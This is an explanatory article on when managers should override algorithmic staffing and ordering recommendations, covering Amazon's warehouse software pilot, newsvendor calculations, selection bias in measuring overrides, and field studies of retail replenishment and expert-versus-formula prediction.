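# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in operations under disruption

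## What an override is and how its effect is measured

A human override occurs when software recommends an action and the person in charge does something else. Retailers, warehouse operators, airlines, railways and power companies use algorithms to recommend how much stock to order, where to put staff, when to service a machine and how to route traffic around a blockage. They usually let a manager change the recommendation before anyone acts on it. Some of these changes save money or prevent an accident, while others replace a recommendation that was better than the manager's decision. It is hard to tell which changes help, especially after a sudden shock, when the algorithm's past data are misleading and the manager's experience, which comes from the same past, may be misleading too.

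### Amazon's staffing software

In a recent example, Business Insider reported in June 2026, from internal company documents, that Amazon was testing a program called Full Facility Load Balancing. According to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish summary of the report, the program uses package volumes, forecasts and other operating data to recalculate about every three minutes where a warehouse needs people, and recommends moving workers between areas. The internally projected gain was $193 million and nearly 7 million labour hours a year. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon called both figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

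A second Business Insider report, in July, was about the managers. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of it, describes two companion programs: DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records the attendance of workers in support roles. Amazon introduced all of these as aids to the manager. Some managers ignored the staffing advice, asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls, or worked around them. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some sites had too many staff and that managers edited time records to hide hours and exploited loopholes in the rules.

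The managers had different kinds of reasons for overriding the software. Several complained that it cut staff after a brief dip in package volume, pulled people out of urgent areas, and left workers unable to take a new task while one system synchronised with another. One manager blamed the automatic moves for packages that kept circulating through the building instead of going through the first time. Another pointed to knowledge the software lacked, asking on the messaging service Slack whether it understood that "Henry", who was tall and heavy, was far better at chasing work than "Henrietta", who was 67 and under five feet. Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own area to protect its output, which may or may not have been good for the warehouse as a whole.

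Amazon concluded that advice alone was not enough. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes a document in which the company's planners called enforcement their "highest-leverage mechanism" and wrote that "hard enforcement" was the end goal for 2026. Amazon's road map included limits on how far a manager could deviate from the algorithm's proposal, and Newmoney, a Greek business site, adds that the company planned to monitor every deviation. An early trial of enforcement met immediate resistance. One warehouse manager wrote to ask that it be turned off at once, with an explanation to follow, and within minutes a product manager agreed to suspend it temporarily.

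Amazon said the premise of the July report was wrong. A spokesperson said the company was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. Amazon said the quotations came from an early planning document and from a Slack channel set up to collect criticism from a few managers during the pilot, and that neither reflected how the system now worked. According to UNIAN's *Менеджеры Amazon умоляли Безоса отключить ИИ на складах компании*, the company also said it would make adjustments before deciding whether to expand.

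All the press accounts rely on Business Insider's reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. None of them reports how many overrides occurred or compares the results of following the software with those of overriding it. The case shows reasonably well what managers did and the reasons they gave, but not whether the warehouses ran better or worse as a result.

### The vocabulary

A *recommendation* is a specific action or quantity that an algorithm proposes and a person may accept or change, such as sending four people from packing to the loading dock or ordering 100 units. An *override* is any decision that departs from the recommendation, whether the manager changes it, delays it or ignores it. In a warehouse where the numbers refresh every three minutes, a manager who does nothing for fifteen minutes has overridden the software. *Adherence* means carrying out the recommendation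 unchanged, and companies can count how often this happens. *ORPR* (2025), which reports a field test of inventory software at the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses an "automation rate", the percentage of restocking decisions that come from the model and that the company adopts for execution.

*Discretion* is the right to override, and *enforcement* is a rule or software limit that removes or restricts that right. A manager can hold the right for years and hardly use it, so a low override rate does not show who has final authority. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) clearly separates discretion from enforcement in a pricing experiment. In one version, participants could ask for an algorithm's price at the start of each period and still override it at any time. In the other, participants who chose the algorithm gave up every price decision until the period ended. Enforcement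 is less complete in real workplaces. By editing time records, Amazon's managers secretly kept some of the discretion that the company wanted to take from them.

The remark about Henry and Henrietta is a claim to *private information*, meaning relevant knowledge that the manager has and the algorithm lacks. The opposite diagnosis is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement even though the algorithm performs better. A refusal alone is therefore not enough to diagnose aversion. Someone must also compare the manager's results with the algorithm's, and the coverage of Amazon's pilot contains no such comparison.

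A *disruption* is an abrupt event, such as a port closure or a lockdown, that changes demand, supply or equipment so much that past data become misleading. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports that Amazon's managers complained about short dips in package volume, after which work could pick up again within minutes, so these dips are ordinary variation rather than disruptions. Software that overreacts to ordinary variation is faulty. The Amazon dispute is therefore mostly about overrides in normal operation, and its lessons may not apply to a week in which half the suppliers have stopped delivering.

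An override changes one decision and leaves the algorithm as it was, so the same inputs will produce the same recommendation next time. Retraining changes the algorithm itself. Engineers fit it again to newer data, and every later recommendation may differ. Retraining requires data from after the event, and there are hardly any in the first days of a disruption. Switching the algorithm off removes its good recommendations along with its bad ones and leaves the manager to decide everything unaided. In the Slack exchange at Amazon, the product manager took the milder step of suspending enforcement, after which the software can keep making recommendations but managers can refuse them again. A company that confuses these remedies may scrap a sound program over one bad recommendation, or may correct by hand, every day for months, an error that retraining would have removed.

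### How a disruption spoils a recommendation

The inputs may fall outside the range of past data. Suppose a forecasting program has learned from years in which weekly orders ranged between 500 and 1,500, and one week 4,000 arrive. The program still produces a forecast, but it does so by extending a pattern beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Software can detect this problem without human help, since it only has to compare the new inputs with the old ones.

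In other cases the inputs look normal, but their relation to the outcome has changed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Amazon had added 400,000 workers during the pandemic. A model that had learned how many packages twenty experienced workers move in an hour would have overestimated the output of twenty recruits, even though a head count of twenty was normal. The error becomes apparent when forecasts keep missing in the same direction, or earlier if someone on the floor has watched the recruits work and is listened to.

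The objective can also stop fitting the situation while the forecast stays accurate. An ordering program weighs the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock. If a flood cuts the only road into a town for a month, running out of infant formula there does far more harm than a lost sale, even if the demand forecast is exactly right. Checking the forecast against actual demand won't reveal this fault, so someone has to know that the costs have changed and enter the new ones.

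### When an override pays

Whichever fault is at work, the manager should override when the expected loss from the recommendation, given everything known, exceeds the expected loss from the alternative. With K standing for everything known, the condition is:

E[loss from the recommendation | K] > E[loss from the alternative | K]

The expected loss is the average loss over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. "Everything known" includes both the manager's private information and the recommendation itself. If a program has forecast well for years and now proposes 100, that is some evidence against ordering 130. The loss in the rule is the company's, so a manager who keeps six people idle to protect one area's figures may be acting sensibly for that area and still be breaking the rule. The comparison is always with a particular alternative, so a bad recommendation does not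 make every departure from it good.

In this example, the algorithm recommends ordering 100 units and the manager orders 130. Each unit of unmet demand costs 4 in lost profit and customer goodwill, and each unsold unit costs 1. The table shows the loss from each order at several levels of demand.

| Demand | Loss if the order is 100 | Loss if the order is 130 | Saving from the override |
|---|---|---|---|
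| 90 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| 106 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 120 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 140 | 160 | 40 | 120 |

Suppose that demand can only be 100 or 120. The override saves 70 if demand is 120 and loses 30 if it is 100. If p is the chance of 120, the override's expected saving exceeds its expected loss when 70p > 30(1 − p), or p > 30%. A one-in-three chance of 120 is therefore enough to justify the override, even though 100 is more likely, because running out costs so much more than having stock left over.

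The example also shows that an override can be in the right direction but too large. An order of 120 would save 80 if demand is 120 and lose only 20 if it is 100, so it is worthwhile on average when the chance of the higher demand is above 20%. If that chance is between 20% and 30%, the manager is right to raise the order, but raising it to 130 is worse than leaving it unchanged.

The same 20% figure determines what a competent algorithm would recommend. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy papers before knowing the day's demand. The best order is the quantity at which the probability of meeting all demand equals the cost of a unit short divided by the sum of the costs of a unit short and a unit left over. Here that is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of running short. An algorithm that works this way already adds *safety stock*,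 extra inventory held against errors in the demand forecast, and it would recommend 100 only if it forecast a less than 20% chance that demand would be 120. So a manager who raises the order to 130 because running out is expensive is counting that cost twice. To justify 130, the manager needs a reason that raises the chance from below 20% to above 30%, or one that changes the costs. If the flood raises the cost of a unit short from 4 to 9, the saving at demand of 120 becomes 170, and the threshold falls from 30% to 15% even if the manager and the algorithm agree about demand.

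People have trouble finding the right order quantity on their own. In a 2000 experiment, Schweitzer and Cachon gave participants one product that cost 3 francs and sold for 12, for which the target probability is 75%, and another that cost 9 and sold for 12, for which it is 25%. On average, participants ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which reruns the experiment with language models in place of people. This is a reason to give managers a calculation, but it does not settle what they should do once the inputs to that calculation are wrong.

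One outcome cannot show whether an override was wise. If the chance that demand is 120 is 40%, ordering 130 saves 10 on average (0.4 × 70 less 0.6 × 30), but six times in ten demand is 100 and the order loses 30. If the chance is only 20%, the same order loses 10 on average but still turns out well one time in five. Judging managers by the result of each decision would therefore punish the better override more often than not. In the 40% case, it takes roughly a hundred independent orders before the average saving is two standard errors above zero, the usual test for ruling out luck. A disruption rarely involves a hundred comparable decisions, and the decisions it does involve are not independent, because the same shock affects them all.

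### Why the obvious comparison misleads

Judging an override means comparing what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened under the other decision. Records sometimes contain enough information to work out the counterfactual. If the manager orders 130 and sells 120, we can calculate what the recommended order of 100 would have cost. But if the manager accepts the recommended 100 and sells out, the records show only sales of 100, and we can't tell whether demand was 101 or 160. An upward override is therefore easier to judge than adherence, even in this simple setting.

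Even with thousands of decisions on file, a company can't measure the effect of overrides just by comparing overridden cases with accepted ones, because managers do not override at random. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) notes that the probability of accepting a recommendation varies from case to case, and managers have good reason to step in when a case is hard. In an invented example, a manager accepts the recommendations for 80 routine orders, with an average loss of 10, and overrides them for 20 difficult orders, with an average loss of 40. The average loss is four times as high for the overridden orders, but overriding may still have helped. If accepting the recommendations for the difficult orders would have led to an average loss of 60, overriding reduced it by 20. If the average would have been 30, overriding raised it by 10. The company's records would be the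 same in both cases. If managers instead tend to adjust easy orders and leave hard ones to the software, the comparison can make overriding look better than it is.

Selection bias can affect even a planned trial. For the 30-day test at JD.com in September 2025, managers chose which products the new model would handle, and they favoured products with high automation rates so that human intervention would disturb the comparison less. This was a reasonable way to judge the model, but it meant that the treated products differed from the rest from the start. It also makes *ORPR* a poor guide to the products that managers override most, where the value of discretion is most in doubt.

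Because of this difficulty, Amazon's planners wrote that no one could meaningfully measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. They had a point, because if managers replace recommendations whenever they dislike them, the company never sees how the disputed recommendations would have turned out. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* also reports that the constant overriding seemed to keep the system from working properly at all. But if the company enforced every recommendation everywhere, it would never see the results of the overrides it had forbidden. To measure the effect of overriding, it needs results from both followed and overridden recommendations in similar cases.

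### What each kind of study can show

Random assignment comes closest to providing a fair comparison. The company randomly picks the products, shifts or warehouses in which managers lose the right to override, then compares average results across all decisions in each group, including those that nobody would have overridden. Randomization spreads the hard cases evenly, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from discretion. This comparison measures the effect of *having* the right to override, with good and bad overrides mixed together. If managers override one order in ten and save 20 each time, the groups differ by only 2 per order, and a small trial will miss the difference.

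An average of this kind can also hide opposite effects. Kesavan and Kushwaha published a field experiment in 2020 on merchants' power to override data-driven tools, and *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* cites it as evidence that discretion may be effective only for some types of products. A finer design would have managers enter every override they want, with random selection determining which ones take effect. This would measure the effects of the overrides themselves, by product or by the manager's stated reason, but it would block some overrides that the manager believes are urgent.

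Randomised trials also have limits. Where decisions interact, the groups affect each other's results. A worker whom the software moves out of an enforced area turns up in a free one, so a staffing trial would have to randomise whole buildings. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, warns that a trial's results may depend on how people respond to the tool, and that this response can change outside the trial. For example, people might rely on the tool less if there were more *false alarms*, warnings of a failure that was not going to happen. The study recommends recording the algorithm's outputs and how people interpreted and used them, which most companies could do without an experiment. A trial in a calm year also measures discretion only under calm conditions. Nobody can schedule a disruption, and few executives would assign decisions at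 random during one.

Simulation avoids that problem by replaying the past. The analyst takes the recorded demand, replaces the override with the recommendation, and calculates the resulting loss. This works well for an order quantity if the analyst knows the true demand and costs. Simulation can also cover rare events, and it puts no customer at risk. It works less well where each decision changes the situation for the next one. To simulate an Amazon warehouse under full adherence, the analyst would need a model of how packages flow, queue and recirculate when people move, and the result would be only as reliable as that model. A worse problem arises after a disruption if the analyst builds the simulator from the same past data as the algorithm, because the simulator will share the algorithm's errors and make a bad recommendation look good.

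The weakest of the common designs compares results before and after a change in the rules. Bloomberg Businessweek reported an earlier case of this sort at Amazon. In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of a large warehouse near Seattle to rely on AutoFlow, a program that updated its staffing recommendations every 15 minutes, and to override it only if they saw something go wrong. At first the software overreacted to modest shifts in demand, sending workers to new stations and then back a couple of hours later. Evan Shobe, who then ran the shipping department, said his team would have done better than the software. The recommendations improved over time.

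Restricting the managers' discretion may have succeeded, but the account gives no measured effect, and the program, the managers' skill in working with it, the mix of goods and the season could all have changed at the same time. The account also does not show whether the software would have improved just as fast if the managers had kept overriding it and the engineers had studied each override. A before-and-after comparison is more persuasive when it includes similar sites that kept the old rule. It is close to useless when the change of rule coincides with a disruption, because the disruption alone could explain almost any result.

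Evidence is hard to obtain, and people who study or manage these systems hold three views. One is that companies should enforce the algorithm's recommendations, because managers' overrides lose more on average than they save. Another is that managers should keep the final decision, because they know things the algorithm does not and can respond when past patterns no longer hold. The third is that companies should allow overrides only where there is reason beforehand to expect the manager to do better than the algorithm.

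## The case for enforcing the recommendation

Supporters of enforcement can admit that managers sometimes know better, because their claim is about the average override. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, split the expected result of algorithm-assisted decisions into what direct implementation of the recommendations would achieve and what people add or lose by departing from them. In the terms used here:

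result with discretion = result under full adherence + (share of decisions overridden × average gain per override)

Supporters of enforcement expect overrides to lose the company money on average because managers are inconsistent, handle extra information badly and may have aims of their own. They add that constant overriding keeps the algorithm from improving, so even full adherence in later years would produce worse results than it could have.

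### The same rule in every store

An algorithm applies the same rule on every shift and at every site, while managers in similar situations order differently. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (2023) examines two years of daily data from LCBO, the Ontario liquor retailer, where 634 store managers made the inventory decisions. Demand, store size, category and location explained less than half of the differences between the managers' ordering rules. Some of the remaining differences may reflect unmeasured local conditions. But the study also used each manager's orders to estimate their perceived costs of storing, ordering and running out of stock, and the variation in these perceived costs was correlated with the managers' education and experience.

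*Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* estimates what differences in managers' skill cost by removing the part of the estimated costs attributed to managers and recalculating the orders. Centralized ordering reduced costs by eliminating these differences, but the harm from delayed information offset the benefit. This is a stronger argument against a distant planner than against software that receives each store's sales immediately. The comparison is a simulation, and it depends on the cost model being right.

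A consistent rule also repeats its mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall automatic pricing programs that priced a textbook at $23 million and put thousands of products on sale at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Smaller errors can add up too. Suppose the managers of 634 stores each miss the right order by about 30 units, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the chain's total order is off by about 755 units (30 × √634). A program that orders 5 units too few in every store is more accurate for each store, but it leaves the chain 3,170 units short.

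### Experts against formulas

Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study in which counsellors predicted the grades of college freshmen. An equation predicted the same grades using only an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

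In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies. He scored one for the experts, but a later correction of its statistics made it a tie, so the formula equalled or beat the experts in every case. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies on health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Grove and Meehl report that 64 of the 136 studies (47%) favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 (6%) favoured the expert. A study counted as a win for either side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Under other analyses, the formula clearly won in as few as 33% of the studies.

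The experts did worse than the formula even though they never had less data, and in most of the studies they had all the formula's data and more. Experience and professional training made little or no difference.

It is less clear how far this applies to operations. The studies covered medical diagnosis, treatment outcomes, success in training, parole violations and, closest to business, the bankruptcy of firms. Like a parole board, a manager reordering soup weighs the same few facts repeatedly in similar cases. But the board predicts an outcome, while the manager chooses a quantity, faces different costs for ordering too much and too little, and carries any leftover stock into the next day. The manager can also compromise, for example by ordering 115 units when the recommendation is 100 and their own estimate is 130, whereas a parole board must either release a prisoner or not.

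The meta-analysis also left out the studies that most resemble overriding. It excluded comparisons in which each side had information the other lacked, which is the usual situation in operations. The software has years of sales data, for example, while the manager has heard about a street festival. It also excluded some comparisons in which the experts could decline to judge difficult cases, because a fair comparison requires both sides to judge the same cases. A manager who accepts 95 recommendations and changes five is similarly choosing which cases to judge. The literature is therefore strong evidence against replacing a good formula with an expert, but much weaker support for forbidding the expert to correct it occasionally.

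### When people can see the algorithm's answer

Managers who override an algorithm's recommendation often do worse than the algorithm would alone, even though they have seen the recommendation and could accept it whenever in doubt. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. The assisted people did best in only 16. The other 37 do not necessarily all support enforcement, since unassisted people may have done best in some of them. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision tasks.

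An online experiment suggests that some of the losses blamed on managers come from recommendations designed as if nobody would ever change them, although its task was hypothetical. McLaughlin and Spiess had participants make 25 simulated hiring decisions and randomly varied which algorithm advised them. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only where they are uncertain. With its help, they outperformed both unassisted people and the best algorithm working alone.

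Other errors are harder to blame on the advice. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes decision-makers who respond to a stockout (an empty shelf) by ordering *less* than the system proposes. The study attributes this to censorship bias, in which people treat recorded sales as demand and forget the customers who found nothing to buy. If a shop has 40 cartons, sells all 40 and could have sold 60, a manager who assumes demand was 40 will order too few and run out again. Here the override makes the result worse, and the manager has no private information to justify it.

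### Automatic replenishment in convenience stores

*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) describes a field experiment in China in which a convenience store chain introduced a recommendation system in some stores and left others unchanged. According to Chong, in *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, about 20 stores used the system for more than six months in 2019, each stocking some 1,000 different items. The algorithm was a basic moving average, which forecasts demand from the average of recent sales. For each product, the system needed a reorder point, the stock level at which to place an order, and a quantity to order.

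The system raised reorder points and made orders smaller. Service levels, which measure how reliably a store can meet demand from stock, improved by 2.9% without adding inventory or reducing sales or revenue. The time managers spent on ordering fell by 36.5%, from 72 minutes a day to about 45. Many managers began placing orders from home or on the way to work.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an earlier summary of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that managers kept postponing orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. When they followed its advice to order, they tended to order more than it recommended. They also complied least when the algorithm was most precise. The summary calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests that managers trusted their own judgment on easy products and relied on the software when demand was hard to forecast.

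The published version describes similar behaviour more favourably. Managers ordered popular items early or in larger quantities, and said in interviews that they expected increases in demand that the system had not yet detected. They postponed orders for slow sellers because they feared excess stock. The first reason is plausible because a moving average lags behind changes in demand. If the average covers ten days and sales jump from 20 to 40 a day, the forecast is only 22 after one day and 30 after five, and takes ten days to reach 40. A manager who sees a heatwave coming can order more drinks before sales rise.

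Every manager who had the system could override it, so the improvements came from recommendations and discretion together. The experiment therefore did not test full automation, although people sometimes read experiments like it as support for that. Only another group of stores, with compulsory recommendations, could have shown whether overrides increased or reduced the gain. If the compliance trap is real, it favours enforcement, because compulsion would prevent harmful overrides in easy periods and change less in hard ones, when managers tend to comply anyway. Even then, a few very good overrides in hard periods could outweigh many small losses, and the summary does not include the figures needed to tell whether they do.

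### A manager's costs and the company's

A manager can forecast demand well and still order the wrong amount for the company. In the earlier example, a unit short costs the company 4 and a leftover unit costs 1, so the best order covers demand 80% of the time. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, that order is about 117. A manager who hears about every empty shelf and never about leftovers may act as if a unit short cost 9, and so order about 126 to cover demand 90% of the time. This raises the company's expected loss from about 28 to about 30.4 per order. Better information about demand won't remove the extra loss, because the loss comes from how the manager weighs shortages against leftovers.

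*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* gives two reasons why store managers may not follow automatic advice: their incentives differ from the company's, and they think the system performs poorly. Across 19,417 item-store combinations from five supermarkets, managers consistently brought orders forward. That pattern alone does not show whose interests they were serving. Ordering early may spare the manager a difficult delivery day at the company's expense. It may also save shelf-stacking labour that the system's cost calculation omits, in which case the override corrects a fault in the system's objective.

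Besides enforcing the recommendation, a company could correct bad incentives by charging leftover stock to the manager's budget. Enforcement may also move the conflict somewhere less visible. Amazon's managers edited time records, and a store manager who cannot change an order can still misreport the stock count. The algorithm then calculates from false data, even though the company's records show perfect adherence.

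### Learning from a system that people override

Amazon's planners had difficulty measuring their algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, and the same problem makes an algorithm harder to improve. Engineers correct an algorithm by comparing its recommendations with what happened when someone followed them, but they have no such results for the recommendations that managers overrode. The algorithm may then stay poor at the disputed cases, which gives managers a reason to keep overriding it.

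Universal adherence would leave some of this problem in place. In JD.com's trial of its new inventory model, *ORPR* left out the stockout rate and the resulting losses because nobody could infer what other orders would have produced. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) mentions a more severe case, in which a decision-maker gets performance data only by acting, as when a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. An enforced rule that never recommends acting in certain cases will never produce evidence about them. Overrides can fill such gaps when a larger order reveals demand that the recommended one would have hidden. They can also point engineers to possible errors in the algorithm. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites a replenishment experiment in which people were more likely to override an AI system when it was wrong.

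McLaughlin and Spiess also consider learning from randomized recommendations, which managers remain free to refuse. Suppose the software randomly proposes either its usual order or a larger one. Managers place the larger order 70% of the time when it is proposed and never otherwise, and results average 7 better per order in the group that received the larger proposal. If the proposal affected results only through the order itself, the larger order improved results by an average of 10 (7 ÷ 0.7) where managers accepted it.

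This method works only if managers follow some of the recommendations. The number of orders it requires is proportional to the inverse square of the adherence rate. Compared with full adherence, the company needs about 23% more orders at 90% adherence and a hundred times as many at 10%. The argument from learning is therefore a good one against overriding nearly everything, but it gives little reason to forbid occasional overrides.

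### The objection from disruption

Almost all of this evidence comes from conditions in which the past was a reasonable guide. An algorithm that outperforms people on average in those conditions may do worse than them after a shock. Grove and Meehl answered an early form of this objection from clinicians who doubted that a formula developed elsewhere would suit their own patients. They argued that a formula that is 20% more accurate than the clinician can lose 10% in a new setting and still be more accurate. They also pointed out that the clinician's own "subjective equation" was learned from other patients and may transfer just as badly.

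The first reply holds only if there is no positive reason to think that the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones, and a port closure or a lockdown gives a company such a reason to think that its new orders are extremely unlike its old ones. The second reply still holds, because the manager's experience is out of date too. Some human errors should also become more frequent after a shock. For example, stockouts are more common then, so managers who order less after every stockout have more chances to make that mistake.

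Supporters of enforcement can accept that the algorithm gets worse in a disruption and still prefer it, because managers may get worse too. Suppose the algorithm's average error is normally 10 units and the managers' is 15. If a disruption triples the algorithm's error to 30, the managers are more accurate only if their own error stays below 30.

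## The case for leaving managers the final decision

The best example in favor of leaving managers the final decision comes from Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review is central to the case for enforcing algorithmic recommendations. In his example, a formula uses a man's age, job and habits to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. Any sensible person would ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

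Some psychologists of the time made a much broader objection to formulas. Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Taken strictly, this would rule out learning from any past cases, including those that make up a manager's experience. Under the broken-leg argument, the observer follows the formula on almost every evening and overrides it only when he or she has a fact that is certain, practically settles the outcome, and is not used by the formula.

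The formula omits broken legs because they are rare. If a broken leg keeps a man at home on one evening in 2,000, a record of 500 evenings probably contains no such evening. Engineers could add a variable for broken legs, but they would also need variables for burst pipes, sick children and thousands of other things that hardly ever matter.

### Why a disruption should multiply the exceptions

When a port closes, every product that normally comes through it becomes a broken-leg case, because a buyer who has read the news knows about the closure well before it shows up in the sales data. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* cites retail evidence that merchants' information advantage over the algorithm grows when it has little history for a product, although overriding lowered results on average. After a disruption, even a product with ten years of sales data may have only a week of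 relevant history.

An ordering experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) includes a case close to Meehl's. Some orders were lost, so the right response was to write them off and order more than a standard inventory formula recommended. Participants saw recommendations from a language model, which sometimes failed to account for the loss and repeated the formula's answer. When it did, they ordered considerably more than it recommended. They also often departed much further from the advice just after demand jumped, and on the whole their decisions improved on the recommendations. The timing suggests that they were reacting to new information, though it does not show that each reaction was right.

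Meehl warned that people see "broken legs", exceptions that justify overriding a formula, too often. A rumour about a competitor or a bad feeling can seem like decisive evidence. The harm this does depends on how common real exceptions are. Suppose a manager recognises 90% of real exceptions but also mistakes 5% of ordinary orders for exceptions. As in the earlier ordering example, a justified override saves 70 and an unjustified one loses 30.

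| Per 1,000 orders | 1% are real exceptions | 20% are real exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Justified overrides | 9 | 180 |
| Unjustified overrides | about 50 | 40 |
| Total saved | 630 | 12,600 |
| Total lost | 1,485 | 1,200 |
| Net result | −855 | +11,400 |

The manager is equally good at spotting real exceptions in both columns. In the quiet period, five out of six overrides are mistakes, and the company would do better to forbid them all. Overrides do more good than harm once real exceptions exceed about 2.3% of orders.

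A disruption may confuse the manager too, but with exceptions at 20%, the manager would have to misjudge more than half of the ordinary orders before overriding would lose money. The argument is more vulnerable to missed exceptions. A manager who knows that things have changed, but not which orders are affected, may catch only 10% of the real exceptions, and then the net gain falls from 11,400 to 200. The broken-leg argument therefore requires managers to know something more specific than that times are unusual.

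### Costs that the algorithm leaves out

A manager who agrees with the forecast can also have a good reason to change the order. Suppose a supermarket's software schedules 300 cases for Tuesday and 900 for Friday, and the staff can shelve 600 in a normal day. The extra 300 cases on Friday require overtime at 0.50 a case, or 150. If the manager has them delivered on Tuesday instead, three days of storage at 0.05 per case per day cost 45, so the change saves 105. Software that counts only storage and shortages would count the change as a loss of 45, and a better demand forecast would not correct that.

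The supermarket managers who brought their orders forward were doing much the same. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, by Van Donselaar and colleagues, compared the system's advice with orders, shipments and checkout data, and found that the managers were moving orders from peak to off-peak days. Several product characteristics helped to explain the shifts: the size of a delivery case relative to the item's average demand, shelf space, product variety, uncertainty of demand, and errors in allowing for seasonality. The researchers inferred from this that managers were taking account of two things the system ignored, the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. The attention to handling costs could also reflect managers' wish to reduce their own workload on peak days. The attention to extra sales is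 harder to explain by self-interest, since those sales go to the company.

The researchers then built the managers' behaviour into a new ordering rule. They drew on "management coefficients" theory, associated with a 1963 paper by Edward Bowman, which holds that managers often respond to the right things, but inconsistently. A rule based on their average response keeps their knowledge without the inconsistency. Van Donselaar and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly managers shifted orders in response to each characteristic, then applied those average shifts to the system's advice. In a 2007 version of the study, they described the method as mimicking the managers. The rule outperformed the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly with about the same average days of inventory. This should save money, but it is not a measured increase in profit.

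This result supports discretion but also limits the case for it. The managers' overrides revealed costs that the system's designers had missed, and strict enforcement would have left no overrides to learn from. But once the rule includes handling costs, managers no longer need to override it to account for them. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* describes similar work on predicting how long operations will take. Researchers fed people's adjustments into the prediction algorithm, which improved its predictions even though people's own forecasts were less accurate. In both cases the company can use what people know without letting them decide. This takes time, however, because a regression requires many past overrides. If a flood changes the cost of a shortage on Monday, only a person can allow for it on Tuesday, by overriding the order or entering the new cost.

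Managers can also act on costs that do not exist. In *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, a study of Ontario liquor stores, removing the manager-specific part of the estimated costs cut average inventory from 26.8 to 22.1 days of sales, with almost no effect on stockouts or revenue. If managers were mistaken about those costs, the chain was paying to store nearly five days of unnecessary stock. A real cost should affect the orders of anyone who runs a similar store or handles a similar product. The supermarket overrides varied with product characteristics, as real handling costs would, while the Ontario estimate isolates differences between managers. The supermarket overrides are therefore more likely to reflect real knowledge, though an Ontario manager may still have known something about one store that the model could not separate from the manager.

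### Bakers and route planners

A regression can account for case sizes because they are already in the company's database, but some local knowledge is harder to write down. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, looked for patterns in almost 1,000,000 forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe and used interviews to explain those patterns. The bakery workers overruled the algorithm deliberately, for two kinds of reasons. They used information from the situation and from their senses that the system would not otherwise have considered, and they acted on motives that were central to their craft but made no sense as economic efficiency.

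The first reason fits the argument for discretion well. It resembles the Amazon manager's remark about who was good at chasing work, but rests on far more decisions. The second supports the argument less clearly. If customers come to the chain because its shelves look generous at closing time, a baker who makes too much bread may be serving an objective that head office forgot to give the algorithm. If they don't, the baker's pride is costing the company money. Schmitt and colleagues explain why people overrule the forecasts, and a million decisions firmly establish the pattern, but this leaves open whether following the overruled forecasts would have led to more waste or to less profit.

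In *Human-AI collaboration in route planning*, Loske and Klumpp (2021) compared depots in German retail logistics and found efficiency advantages at the two that made full use of AI-based routing. This counts against the expectation that local knowledge should help in route planning too, where a planner may know which loading bay is always blocked at eight in the morning. They used "fuzzy" versions of data envelopment analysis, which scores each depot by how much it produces from its inputs relative to the best performers. The fuzzy versions allow for imprecise figures.

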